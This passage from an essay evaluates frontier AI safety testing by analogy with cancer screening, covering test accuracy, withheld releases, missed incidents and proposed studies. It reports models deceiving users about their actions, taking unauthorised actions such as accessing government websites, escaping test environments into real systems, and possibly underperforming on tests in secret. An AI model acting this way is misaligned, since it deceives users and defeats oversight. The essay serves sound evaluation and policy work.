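Kaur recommends better tests rather than larger ones. If a team of experts could break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt to break a model would divide the odds that it is dangerous by nine. An automated test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence against a fault with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The expert test is informative because of the gap between the two success rates, so experts who can break every model learn nothing about whether a particular one is dangerous.

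Nobody has measured these two rates for a real team, and the calculation assumes that the model does not deliberately underperform. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on tests, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

### Decisions that tests changed

The best evidence for testing is that developers have changed their plans because of it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

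The model had also become more persistent, which users generally want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Zeff says the release was scrapped, while Beaumont says it was delayed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has given up the model for good.

Two months later, Anthropic postponed a release by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had found that its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models require. In screening terms, the classifiers are the treatment, so the testing found a fault in the treatment. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei,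 said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied by January.

Together with earlier cases, these make a respectable list:

| Model | What the tests showed | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies' models, 2025 | Testers could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons | Added safeguards before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unusual hacking ability | Gave access only to selected defenders |
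| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Ability to break into well-protected systems | Delayed parts of development and release by several weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | Held the model back |
| A new Anthropic model, November 2026 | Classifiers below the company's standard | Delayed release by six weeks |

Developers probably would not have done all this without the tests. But a changed decision, like an operation after a positive mammogram, shows only that someone acted on the result, not whether the action was needed.

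Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, made this point about GPT-6.1 Astra in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information was not enough to tell how likely the model was to cause harm. The list is also one-sided, because companies have good reason to announce their restraint but no good reason to disclose that they ignored a bad result.

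### Harms that tests missed

Organisers of cancer screening count interval cancers, those that appear between rounds of tests. A rise or fall in their number is a sign of how well a programme is working, years before the death rate can show it. The AI equivalent would be a count of serious incidents involving models that had passed their tests, but nobody keeps a complete one.

It would include Mythos 5's attacks in the British test of July 2026 and the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension. CyberScoop reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments, and that some broke into real systems.

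In September, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont reports that the company then paused training its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. Earlier that month, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Both statements could be true, since the agents may have run on other models, and a model can improve and still misbehave.

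Even an accurate test just before release would have come too late for the incidents that happened during earlier testing or internal use.

These failures do not show that testing is useless, any more than interval cancers show that mammography is useless. To judge whether testing is useful, researchers would need to know how many incidents would have happened without it.

### How to evaluate the programme

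No one has done a controlled comparison of tested and untested frontier models. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how well companies' safety frameworks work, and too early to judge how the new laws affect actual harm. They also found little outside checking of whether companies follow their own frameworks.

WHO's cancer research agency notes that it is impossible to know what would have happened without screening (IARC, 2025). Medical researchers therefore compare large groups. A full trial with AI models would mean releasing some dangerous models untested, which would be indefensible. But several smaller studies could measure parts of the net-benefit formula.

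Some breast screening programmes require the specialists who read mammograms to take regular tests on a standard set of images. AI testers could take a similar test. One team would train some copies of a model to have a hidden ability or bad tendency, using harmless stand-ins for the real danger, and mix them with ordinary copies. A second team would test all the copies without knowing which ones had the planted trait.

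If the testers found 16 of 20 planted dangers, the estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. If they found 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to 71% to 87%. The specificity would be the share of ordinary copies that raised no false alarm. The estimate of sensitivity would probably be too high, because a fault deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

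A developer could register predictions before a release, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance so that they cannot change the measure of success afterwards. It might predict fewer than five unauthorised actions per million tasks in the first six months, or a 10% chance that someone finds a universal jailbreak. Outsiders would later compare the predictions with incident reports. If the developer is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events it rated 10% likely should happen.

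Catastrophes are too rare to test forecasts against, so most of the forecasts would have to concern smaller incidents. The developer would supply both the forecasts and most of the incident reports. If it monitored its models carelessly, it would find few incidents and appear to have predicted well, so an outside auditor would need to check the records.

Comparing companies that test with companies that don't would be misleading, because those that choose to test may also be more careful in other ways, a version of the healthy-volunteer effect. A better study would compare the change in incidents at companies newly required by law to test with the change at companies the law does not yet cover. Comparing places is harder than it was for neuroblastoma screening, because a model developed in California reaches users everywhere. Differences in reporting rules are easier to study. New York's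 deadline for reporting a safety incident is much shorter than California's usual one, so researchers could see which rule reveals more incidents.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's law partly as an experiment whose results could inform federal policy. For that to work, the state would need to collect incident reports in a form researchers can compare over time.

When more software projects apply for early access to a restricted model than the developer can serve, the developer could choose among them by lottery. Researchers would then compare the number of later attacks on the winners and the losers. This would be a randomised trial of one treatment, early access, and it would be fair because some applicants have to wait anyway.

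### Who has to prove what?

The main objection to this approach is that it misplaces the burden of proof. Medicine presumes against screening because most healthy people would be fine if doctors left them alone. An AI developer, by contrast, makes and sells the product that may be dangerous. Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone debated OpenAI's decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. On this view, a frontier model, like a new drug, should count as unsafe until tests show otherwise. Demanding proof that the tests work could give developers an excuse not to test.

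The objection is right that a developer should not release an untested model merely because nobody has proved that testing prevents harm. But that does not make passing a weak test a good reason for release. Kaur recalls that regulators once accepted small drug trials without visible side effects as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, the presumption of danger led them to raise the standard and require trials large enough to detect the harm in question.

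In the earlier example, if 5% of models are dangerous, 1.2% of those that pass the test are dangerous, so releasing a model that passes carries an expected loss of about 12. If half of all models are dangerous, those figures rise to 18% and about 180. A developer that treats a pass as permission to release has to show that the benefits of release exceed the expected loss, which requires knowing how many dangerous models the test misses.

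Drug makers also do not decide for themselves whether they have met the burden of proof. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Amodei has suggested a law that would let the federal testing centre, CAISSI, decide when developers must pause. A regulator with that power would make AI testing much more like drug testing.

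The presumption of danger also applies only to the model, so testers still have to justify any harm their tests cause to outsiders.

### Testing as a source of evidence

Imperfect tests may also be worth running for the information they provide. Bova and colleagues treat testing mainly as a way to learn how dangerous AI systems have become, and argue that a society that badly underestimates the danger will be unprepared. The net-benefit formula leaves out the value of this information. In the weak-treatment example, the net benefit would become positive if the information were worth more than 1.7 to governments, researchers and defenders.

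This argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because defenders can respond to a warning about an open-weight model by fixing their own software, even if the developer does nothing. The argument is weaker for loss of control, where outsiders can do less on their own, although researchers need examples of bad behaviour to study its causes.

The information is valuable only if it reaches people who can use it, and the American centre has stopped publishing its reports. Trends are also visible only if testers repeat the same tests on successive models. Bova and colleagues add that competition can stop developers from acting even on good information.

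Testers can publish their findings without declaring that a model has passed. Reporting what the model could do, how hard they tried to find out, and which dangers they did not examine would keep most of the benefit of testing and reduce the risk of false reassurance.

### Verdicts on benefit and harm

| Criterion | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence of effectiveness | Failed | Failed | Failed |
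| Evaluation planned from the outset | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Benefits outweigh harms | Cannot yet be assessed | Cannot yet be assessed, but likely for closed models | Cannot yet be assessed |

Andermann and colleagues' first criterion requires scientific evidence that screening is effective. No such evidence exists for testing frontier models, so the criterion is not met, although testing may prevent a great deal of harm. The second requires evaluation to be planned from the start, but developers began testing without a plan for measuring whether it reduces harm. California's incident reports are a useful start, but they came years later and nobody has yet linked them to predictions.

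Testing has the most favourable balance of benefit to harm when it screens for biological weapons risks. The tests have caused no known accident, closed models have safeguards that work at least partly, and the possible loss is enormous. For cyberattack, testing has helped defenders find and repair flaws, but it has also led to attacks on real people, and the resulting safeguards hinder some legitimate work. For loss of control, too little is known about the effect of treatment to say whether testing does more good than harm.

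A study with planted dangers would be the best first step. It needs only a willing developer and an independent team of testers, and could be finished within months. It would replace the invented figure for sensitivity with a measured one.
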